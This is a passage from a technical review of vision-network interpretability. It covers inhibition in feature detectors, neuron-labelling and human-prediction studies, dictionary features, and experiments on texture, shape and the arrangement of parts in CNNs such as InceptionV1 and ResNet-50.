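
Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, propose that inhibition gives each detector a "surround" that makes it selective. They argue that most accounts of circuits, which describe how parts add up, are fundamentally incomplete. A typical network has about as many negative weights as positive ones, and a detector is useful only if it stays inactive for things that resemble its target. They tested their proposal by disabling inhibitory connections and report that the results support it, but their conference abstract gives no effect sizes.

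Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, explain the idea with a banana detector that mustn't respond to ducks' bills. With invented numbers, its inputs might be:

| Picture | Excitation | Inhibition | Total | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Duck's bill | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Blue sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

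The detector gives zero for both the bill and the sky. Without its negative weights, it would still give zero for the sky, but it would give 4 for the bill and 5 for the banana, so it would hardly distinguish those two. The negative weights therefore matter for images that excite the detector as well as inhibit it, which Hamblin and colleagues call maximally tense images.

Collecting the images with the most negative totals is a less useful way to study inhibition, because the ReLU turns every negative total into zero. Those images also tend to be hard to interpret. In an experiment, people learned to predict a neuron's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones in InceptionV1's first layer but not in later layers.

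For the curve detector 3b:379, some tense images had a curve at the right angle in one place and an opposing curve in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, and their causes were much harder to identify. The circle detector from the 2022 pruning study is a clearer example. A right-angled corner has the same tangents as an arc at its two ends, so a detector that only added up tangents should respond slightly to corners. But corners pushed the detector's total below zero at every size and rotation, which helps it distinguish circles from squares.

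The removal experiments would have missed this kind of inhibition. Cross-layer attribution selects the largest positive scores, and Kwon and colleagues set negative effects to zero, so both methods favour excitatory neurons. Removing a circuit can't show that its inhibitory neurons were left out, because losing the excitatory ones is enough to destroy the response. Keeping only the circuit would show the omission, because the detector would start responding to lookalikes. To test the car circuit, researchers could keep only the connections from the window, wheel and car body neurons, then show the network buses, carts and trains.

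Negative weights are also hard to interpret because, in superposition, they can have a second use, cancelling interference from features unrelated to the detector. Hamblin and colleagues showed this with small networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each output received input only from its own number. With fewer hidden neurons, unrelated numbers also excited and inhibited each output, and the two effects mostly cancelled.

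Hamblin and colleagues found signs of the same problem in InceptionV1. For 20 random neurons in each layer, they collected the images that produced the most combined excitation and inhibition. In deeper layers, different neurons increasingly shared these images, although the images that activated them most were still nearly all different. It would be odd if so many unrelated detectors had to reject the same images, so they attribute the overlap to superposition. A large negative weight into a car neuron might therefore help it reject buses, or it might only cancel interference. They conclude that explaining inhibition clearly in deep layers will probably require separating the features first, which is a reason to use dictionaries.

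Inhibition may also explain why pruned circuits for whole categories can score higher than the full network. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, extended the pruning method to each of AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. They scored each circuit on how well it could substitute for the original category unit. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. The score peaked at 188% of the unpruned level, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left.

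Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways that interfere with each other. A simpler explanation may be that removing inhibition makes the unit easier to activate, which could raise the score if it mainly depends on recognizing a category's own images. Counting how often each pruned circuit responds to the wrong category would help decide between these explanations.

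The circuits for different categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their wiring. Where two circuits are almost identical, cutting one also damages the other, so removing a concept is likely to be much harder for some ImageNet categories than for the ten dissimilar concepts in CatFish. We would expect heavy sharing if several vehicles use the same wheel detector. But categories could also share wiring because they need the same edge and colour detectors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the overlap layer by layer, as Hamblin and colleagues did for terriers and metal cylinders.

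## Comparing units with labelled parts and human judgement

Researchers studied the car neuron and the curve detectors in detail because they were clear examples, so these cases don't show how many neurons in a layer respond to a nameable part, or whether dictionary features do so more often. To find out, researchers have to score every unit in a layer, or a random sample, by the same rule. One approach compares where a unit is active with outlines people have drawn around objects and parts. Another tests whether someone who has seen examples of a unit's responses can predict its response to a new image.

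### Matching neurons to labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several labelled image collections into a dataset called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark exact pixels. For each neuron $k$, they found the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged its activation map to the size of the photograph and kept the region $M_k$ above that level. They then compared this region with the region $L_c$ that people had marked for each concept $c$:

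$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the images $x$. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

The threshold has to be low because the active area is fixed. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the neuron is active on 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.1, even if the neuron's whole active area lies on the concept. But a low threshold also accepts neurons that detect something else. Suppose a curve detector is active on 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 2,000, and the two share 120. The score is 120/2,880, or 0.042, so the neuron counts as a wheel detector although 88% of its active area is not on wheels.

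The OpenAI team noticed this problem when they sorted InceptionV1's early layers by hand. In mixed3b, the method often labelled apparent curve, boundary and eye detectors as weak detectors of objects that the network was unlikely to detect so early. Neuron 372's best match was cats, but it seems to respond to whiskers pointing left. These errors are especially harmful in a study of composition, because they make detectors of whole objects seem to appear before detectors of their parts.

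Part of the cause is that Broden has no category for plain shapes. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from the labels. They also asked people whether the automatic labels for neurons in a scene-recognition AlexNet described the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly. Among the neurons that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last of the five convolutional layers and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. The method is therefore more trustworthy for objects and parts in late layers than for the shapes that make them up.

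Subject to that limitation, the results support the expected order. Colours and textures dominate AlexNet's first two layers, and more object and part detectors appear in the fifth. Because Bau and colleagues scored every neuron, this pattern can't come from choosing good examples.

They also tested whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. They replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those neurons, at right angles to each other. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the next layer could undo this rotation exactly, so the network would lose no accuracy. Neurons are therefore much better units than random mixtures, but the test doesn't show whether they are better than dictionary features, because a dictionary method chooses its directions to fit the activations.

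### How many parts have a detector?

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, started from the parts and looked for matching neurons. They used an AlexNet further trained to locate objects, and photographs in which people had marked 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Each peak in a neuron's activation map counted as a detection. Since the region a neuron responds to rarely fits a part closely, they trained a small model for each pair of neuron and part to move and resize the region. A detection was correct if its overlap with a marked part was at least 0.4.

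Each neuron's score was its average precision, which is high when a detector finds most examples of a part with few false alarms. The next step was a search for the group of neurons whose pooled detections scored best. The table gives averages over the 105 parts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Layer | Best single neuron | Best group found | All neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
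| 2 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 9.2 |

Only 34 of the 105 parts reached a score of 30, even with groups of neurons, which contained about 19 neurons on average in layer 5. Large or distinctive parts scored highest. A single layer 5 neuron scored 57 for bicycle wheels, while the best group for aeroplane engines scored 7.

These numbers are low considering that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cropped each image to the object and used images from the network's own training set, both of which make detection easier. Without the resizing step, the average for single neurons in layer 5 fell from 19.0 to 6.1. Under a looser criterion, which required finding at least half of a part's examples and ignored false alarms, the number of parts that qualified rose from 34 to 71. Many parts therefore activate some neurons reliably, but those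 neurons also respond to other things.

Groups of neurons could outperform single neurons even without superposition, because pooling their detections lets each neuron cover a different appearance of the part, such as a wheel seen from the side or at an angle. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit similarly combines neurons for heads facing left and right, and each of its neurons has a clear meaning.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used combinations closer to the directions in a dictionary. For each Broden concept, they learned a weight for every neuron in a layer and used the weighted sum to predict which pixels belonged to the concept:

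$$M(x;\mathbf w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb 1[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

The bracket is 1 where neuron $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. On images held out from training, these combinations outperformed the best single neuron on average, by up to four times for some colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance peaked with 8 neurons for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

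Eight neurons per part is encouragingly few for anyone who wants to trace a circuit by hand. However, Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on those neurons from labels. Their result shows that a few neurons together carry information about a wheel, but the network's later layers may combine those neurons in other proportions or not use the information.

### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

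Human prediction tests don't depend on a fixed list of concepts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. People then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose which activated the neuron more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks, including InceptionV1, with about 30 people per unit.

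People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and two of the most modern, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were slightly harder. One might have expected larger networks to be easier to understand, since they have more room to give each feature its own neuron.

The 80% figure overstates how easy neurons are to interpret, because the two photographs come from opposite extremes of a neuron's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply, even when the more active photograph came from the 99th percentile. People had learned what the strongest responses looked like, but not enough to predict weaker ones. Later layers receive those weaker responses too, so a label based on top images may leave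 out much of what a neuron contributes to a circuit.

A neuron can also be predictable without having a single meaning. If the nine examples for 4e:55 included both cat faces and car fronts, people could recognize either one in a new photograph and choose correctly. Success in this test is therefore weak evidence that a neuron would serve as a circuit part with a single meaning.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of examples $E$. The model compares each new image with the strongly activating examples $E^+$ and the weakly activating ones $E^-$:

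$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-),\qquad p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

Here $q^+$ is the image that activates the neuron more, $p$ is the estimated chance of choosing it, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human answers. The neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices. For individual neurons, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the noise in the human data would allow. A further test used the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring neurons that people had not yet seen in each of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. People found the high-scoring neurons much easier than random neurons and the low-scoring ones harder.

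They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower. *Network Dissection* had ranked ResNet and VGG above InceptionV1, but it counted the different concepts that had a detector in the last convolutional layer, whereas the newer score measures how predictable the average unit is.

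Most of the detailed circuit case studies come from InceptionV1, whose neurons are the easiest to understand on this measure. Starting from neurons may therefore work less well in other networks.

### Doubts about feature visualization

Researchers often use optimized images to choose labels such as "wheel" and "dog head", so it matters whether people learn anything reliable from these images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that, in InceptionV1, strongly activating photographs helped people more than optimized images did. The nine-network study found the same for every network in which it tested both. With optimized images, accuracy fell almost to chance when the photographs were slightly less extreme.

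Optimized images were used mainly to separate the features that activate a neuron from those that merely appear alongside them, and they might still be better at this. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering patches of photographs. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to dogs' heads should be able to predict that covering the head will reduce its activation more than covering the background. The study found no evidence that optimized images gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives did.

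*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that, for units in InceptionV1's last layer, optimized images and natural images take very different paths through most of the network. An optimized image can therefore activate the right unit without activating the earlier parts that a real object would. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that, for every unit a viewer interprets correctly from optimized images, there is another possible unit that the same viewer would get wrong. People can still interpret real units correctly, but they need some other reason to trust their interpretations.

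The curve detectors have plenty of such support, but the only support for the window, wheel and car body neurons is the layout of their weights. The finding about different paths concerns the last layer, so it may not apply to neurons in the middle of the network.

### Scoring neurons against learned directions

These human tests used single units, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests repeating the covered-patch test on learned directions. The most detailed comparison so far for convolutional networks uses an automatic score. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They took 256 neurons from layer 1, an early layer, and averaged each neuron's activations over all positions. They found directions with K-means,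 which groups images with similar activations and takes the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each neuron or direction by how similar its five most activating images looked.

The K-means directions and a sparse autoencoder both scored higher than the neurons. K-means scored highest, with an average of −0.0159 compared with the autoencoder's best average of −0.0188. The scale is arbitrary, so only the order is meaningful. The K-means directions were also easier to predict than the neurons in an automated version of the two-image test, including with less extreme images. This advantage was largest when images were judged by colour and smallest when they were judged by category.

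This is limited evidence about how networks assemble cars from parts, for two reasons. First, Klindt and colleagues concentrated on layer 1 because their similarity measure agreed with human judgement only in early layers, long before one would expect a wheel or car detector. Second, they found a gap between neurons and directions even in an untrained network, so part of the advantage comes from the images and the network's design rather than from training. Training did shift the units' responses from mostly colour towards category.

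The third limitation is that the score may favour units that respond to similar-looking images over units that detect a part. K-means groups images that activate the whole layer in similar ways, so the images in a group tend to look alike overall. A good wheel detector should respond to bicycles, trucks and prams, which don't look alike, so it could score lower than a direction that responds to nearly identical pictures of one truck. Any score based on whole-image similarity has this problem. Outlining the active region, as *Network Dissection* does, partly avoids it.

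Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later used their automated score to compare a vision model's original layer with dictionaries from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. They describe the analysis as exploratory. The test may also leave dictionaries little room to improve, since the original units already score well and a neuron with two meanings can still be predictable.

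*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied dictionaries on another convolutional network, a ResNet-18 trained to have some clear neurons alongside mixed ones. It compared ways of training the dictionary but did not compare dictionaries with neurons. Giving more weight to reconstructing the clearer neurons made the dictionary features more consistent. Some of a dictionary's clarity may therefore come from neurons that were already clear.

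The evidence for dictionaries is stronger in transformers. In Bağcı and colleagues' comparison on DINOv2, for example, the images that most strongly activated autoencoder features looked more alike than those that most strongly activated neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a broader measure that includes weaker responses as well as the few strongest. It averages the similarity of all pairs of images in a dataset, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature.

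High scores can also depend on the autoencoder's settings. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that autoencoders with only ten active entries scored significantly higher than those with more. A stricter limit on active entries may separate mixed features, but it may also split broad ones, and either would make a feature's images look more alike. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a human study of recent vision models, used dictionary features to avoid polysemantic neurons, so it assumed that these features have an advantage over neurons.

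These results may not carry over to InceptionV1. Its ReLUs act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Many transformer studies instead analyse the running total passed from layer to layer, where no function acts on each number separately, so the individual numbers are a weaker baseline for judging a dictionary. Gorton's examples show that a dictionary can separate some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of overall scores for the dictionary features and the neurons in one of its middle layers.

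### Units with a name and units that matter

People can sometimes name what a unit detects even if the network doesn't use that unit to recognize the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues provide some of the best evidence because they both named neurons and removed them. For each of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer, an annotator looked at the ten images of each kind of object that activated the neuron most strongly, and judged whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7% of the neurons responded to a nameable part of a given object, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. The annotators saw no consistent meaning in most of the neurons.

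One neuron responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. The part names alone don't show whether it is polysemantic or responds to whatever supports an object near the ground.

Setting each neuron to zero in turn and measuring the fall in the object's score showed that about nine neurons per kind of object had a clear effect. Removing those nine together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing all the others lowered it by only 28.8. About 40% of the influential neurons responded to nameable parts, compared with 7% of all neurons, so the network seems to rely on parts.

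The same figures show that matching a nameable part is an unreliable sign that the classifier uses a neuron. For a typical object, about 18 of the 256 neurons (7%) matched a nameable part, but only about four of them were among the nine influential neurons (40%). The other 14 or so had no clear effect when removed alone, though some of them may duplicate each other. About 18% of the influential neurons had no meaning that the annotators could identify, so a study that began with named parts would miss them.

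Sharma makes the same point about dictionary features: the images that activate a feature most strongly can look coherent even if the feature has little effect on the network's output. An effect on the output also doesn't show how the network builds an object detector, because a wheel neuron could raise the score for cars directly without contributing to a car detector.

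## Moving the parts: does their arrangement matter?

The weights into 4c:447 suggest that this neuron would respond much less to a car if the windows were below the wheels. But a network that takes some of its evidence for cars directly from wheels might still recognize the car. Since 2014, researchers have rearranged parts, either inside the network or in the picture, to test whether the classifier as a whole needs the right arrangement.

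### Removing the layout inside the network

The first of these experiments is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, removed the layout from AlexNet's activations in two ways. In one, they kept only each channel's largest value, which records that a wheel, for example, is present but not where it is. In the other, they shuffled the grid positions differently for each photograph, keeping all the channels at a position together. They then used the altered activations to classify photographs containing 20 kinds of object. The table gives mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

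| Convolutional layer | Layout intact | Largest values only | Positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 40.1 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

By layer 5, the layout made little difference to naming objects but mattered much more for locating them. Keeping only the largest values in that layer lowered naming accuracy on ImageNet from 43.2% to 41.5%, while the score for locating objects fell from 47.6 to 25.4.

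However, shuffling layer 5 differs from shuffling the photograph. A dog-head neuron in that layer may respond only when the eyes are above the snout, and its activation still carries that information after being moved. The experiment therefore shows that the arrangement of layer 5's detectors matters little for classification, but it doesn't test whether the arrangement of parts within each detector's window matters.

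Because InceptionV1 averages over the 49 positions of its last layer, it ignores their layout by design. The score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_k v_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)$$

Shuffling the positions reorders the terms of the inner sum but doesn't change its total. If InceptionV1 uses the arrangement of parts, it must do so in the convolutions before this step.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

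*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that can't use the arrangement of parts that are far apart. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1×1 convolutions replace many of the 3×3 ones, so each unit in the top layer receives input from a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet scores each patch separately for every class, then averages the scores across patches.

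A BagNet using 33-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. BagNets often recognized the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up.

A BagNet's 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image. The outermost positions in the car neuron's 5×5 window are 64 pixels apart, so a BagNet can't compare a car window with a wheel at that distance and can only add up the evidence for each. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would then count as better evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

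They also tested whether ordinary networks work this way, by covering several separated patches $\delta_i$ of an image $x$. If a class score $\ell$ simply adds up local evidence, covering the patches together should lower it by the sum of the separate falls:

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

In VGG-16, patches more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, but deeper networks showed more interaction between distant patches. VGG-16 also classified scrambled, texture-like versions of photographs well, with accuracy falling only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The scrambling method preserves statistics of a network's own features, and it was known not to work for ResNets. BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using long-range arrangement, but the evidence that ordinary networks ignore it is strongest for VGG-16.

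### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known challenge to the idea that networks assemble cars from wheels and windows. The researchers used style transfer to make 1,280 images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.2% for InceptionV1, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

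The texture bias came more from the training images than from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. When trained and tested on repainted images, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right label in its top five 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50.

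Preferring texture is different from ignoring how parts are arranged. A network could recognize wheels by their shape, for example, while ignoring where they are. Some of the "textures" Geirhos and colleagues used also contained shapes, because for objects such as bottles they used pictures of many bottles side by side. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes the limitation more precisely, concluding that networks encode short pieces of edge and their relations but are not sensitive to how these fit together as a whole.

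### Suppressing one cue at a time

More recent work has weakened the claim about texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that texture covered the background as well as the object in the mixed images, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence across the image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

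Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than setting two cues against each other. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving edges. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original.

| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
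|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |

The 6×6 shuffle hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than the loss of texture did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. Better training of the same architecture removed much of this weakness.

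The 3×3 shuffle is a more informative test of whether the arrangement of parts matters than the 6×6 shuffle. Its pieces are about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold an entire wheel, while the 6×6 pieces are about 37 pixels wide and often cut through parts. The 6×6 shuffle would reduce the accuracy of even a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, because only about 2% of its patches would fall entirely within one piece, compared with about a third in the 3×3 shuffle. The new edges between pieces could also cause errors.

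The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy under the 3×3 shuffle, so it can usually name an object whose larger pieces have moved. People kept 96.5% of theirs, yet they notice when a face has its mouth above its eyes, so high accuracy on shuffled pictures doesn't show that an observer fails to represent the arrangement. The parts alone may be enough to choose among 16 broad categories. Burgert and colleagues also selected most of their photographs from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which probably made the task easier.

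Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the mixed images. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet category, they identified the shape in only 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. The ratio between two such low figures is a poor measure of how well a network uses either cue, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right would have the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%.

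Kim and colleagues instead showed shape and texture in separate images, using ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. Convolutional networks recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The researchers scored each cue by averaging $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label among the network's guesses. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score, compared with 0.77 on the older images. This even balance depends partly on the choice of categories. The shape images also kept every part in place, so the results are relevant to the dispute about texture but not to whether moving the parts matters.

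### The same pieces in two layouts

The most direct test of arrangement uses pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one layout and an elephant in another. The test had 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network got a pair right only if it named both animals. A network that only counted pieces would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero, while random guessing would score about 1%.

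| Network | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 networks approached human performance. Architecture doesn't explain the differences in score, because SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy. SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Training on repainted images, which greatly increases the preference for shape over texture, barely changed the score. So a network can score well on the older shape test and still fail to use the arrangement of parts.

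Doshi and colleagues also found that, at every layer of ResNet-50, activations were more similar for two different animals made of the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, activations were more similar for the two pictures of the same animal. In the middle layers of DINOv2, restricting each patch to information from its nearest neighbours sharply lowered the score, while blocking only those neighbours had little effect.

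This is much better evidence than ResNet-50's tolerance of shuffled photographs that the network makes limited use of arrangement. ResNet-50 outperformed the BagNets, so it isn't completely insensitive to arrangement. But the pieces are arbitrary squares rather than parts such as wheels or snouts, and Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly test how networks combine parts. The pictures are also generated paintings, which may be harder for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs.

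The training task can make a convolutional network more sensitive to layout. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* tested an Inception network and a ResNet trained to recognize faces. Both detected changes in the spacing of facial features as well as changes in the features themselves. This makes sense because every face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so their presence doesn't distinguish one person from another.

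### Linking pieces of a contour

Arrangement matters for simpler shapes too, since a curve is a set of edges in the right places. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and tested whether 50 people and 1,038 networks could identify the objects from 12 categories. People were right half the time with only 35% of the fragments left. Most networks did barely better than chance, even when the researchers trained a new output layer on fragmented pictures.

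The few networks that performed nearly as well as people had trained on very large datasets, with up to about 5 billion images. Training set size correlated with performance at 0.81, and architecture mattered much less. Both people and networks did better when the fragments were short lines pointing along the outline than when they were dots, which suggests that the direction of each fragment helped them join the pieces.

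A network might fail such a task because its design makes success impossible, or only because its training never required it. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, separated these possibilities using AlexNet, in which information travels only forwards. They showed it grids of 256 small striped patches. In half the pictures, 12 of the patches lined up along a hidden path, and the network had to detect which pictures contained one. With random weights, no layer supported more than 60% accuracy (guessing gives 50%). After ordinary ImageNet training, the best layer reached 68%, and after further training on the task itself, it reached 94.3%.

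The trained network depended on alignment. When the researchers shifted the patches sideways off the path by up to 8 pixels, keeping their spacing and directions nearly the same, accuracy fell almost to chance. Networks also did much worse when the area that each layer receives input from stayed small until a final global stage instead of growing gradually (John, 2025, *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*).

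This supports part of the account of curve detectors in InceptionV1, where each layer joins shorter pieces into longer ones. A feedforward network can detect long contours this way. But the 68% figure shows that learning to classify photographs develops this ability only weakly, at least in AlexNet.

### Which wheel belongs to which car?

A network might detect cars from correctly placed wheels and still not represent which wheel belongs to which car. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, argues that this is a basic difficulty for any network with a fixed structure. People seem to organize a scene as a tree, with nostrils belonging to noses, noses to faces and faces to people, and the tree is different for every image. A conventional program can set aside memory for each new object and store links to its parts. A neural network can't give its neurons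 new roles for each image, because their weights determine what they do and can't change completely from one moment to the next.

One solution is to reserve a group of neurons, called a capsule, for each type of part in each region of the image. Hinton had worked on such systems but came to see a basic weakness in them. If a car headlight and an eye share a capsule, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't exploit what they have in common. His alternative, an imaginary system called GLOM, gives every location a separate vector for each level of the tree. All the locations within one car would share an object-level vector, which would mark them as belonging together.

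When two cars are parked bumper to bumper, InceptionV1's wheel neuron may be active in four places and its car neuron in two, but no known neuron encodes that the second wheel belongs to the first car. That wheel might fall within the windows of both car activations and contribute to both.

A defender of circuits can reply that the circuit claim is only that the network computes a car detector from wheels at certain offsets, which can be true even if the network keeps no record of which wheels belong to which car. Position also gives some of this information, because anyone who knows the weights can work out which wheel activations contributed to which car activation. Hinton himself rejects the common belief that pooling discards the positions of parts, since the channels at one grid point can encode a position more finely than the grid spacing. He also accepts that convolutional networks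 may do more of what he wants than they appear to.

His objection about viewpoint is harder to answer. A graphics program can rotate an object with one simple operation, whereas a convolutional network seems to need many examples of each view. The dog-head circuit fits his description because it has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Using a separate pathway for each view is manageable for a few common views but inefficient for every possible one.

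Another reply, from research on transformers, is that a network can represent which parts belong together without a dedicated neuron for it. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a simple decoder can predict from the activations whether two patches belong to the same object, especially in DINOv2. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) reports that this signal weakens with the distance between the patches and is less reliable for two objects of the same class, such as the two parked cars. Neither result concerns convolutional networks, and the 2025 paper doesn't establish that the signal helps the network recognize anything. *Modern GLOM* (2026) still treats changing part-whole trees as a problem to solve.

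### A layout-sensitive neuron in a layout-tolerant network

The circuit findings and the shuffling experiments can both be right, because a class score can combine a layout-sensitive detector with evidence from parts in any arrangement. As an invented example, suppose the score for cars is 2 for wheels, plus 2 for windows, plus half the output of a car detector that gives 5 for an intact car and 0 for a shuffled one. Shuffling the car would then lower its score from 6.5 to 4.

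| Picture | Wheels | Windows | Half of car detector | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
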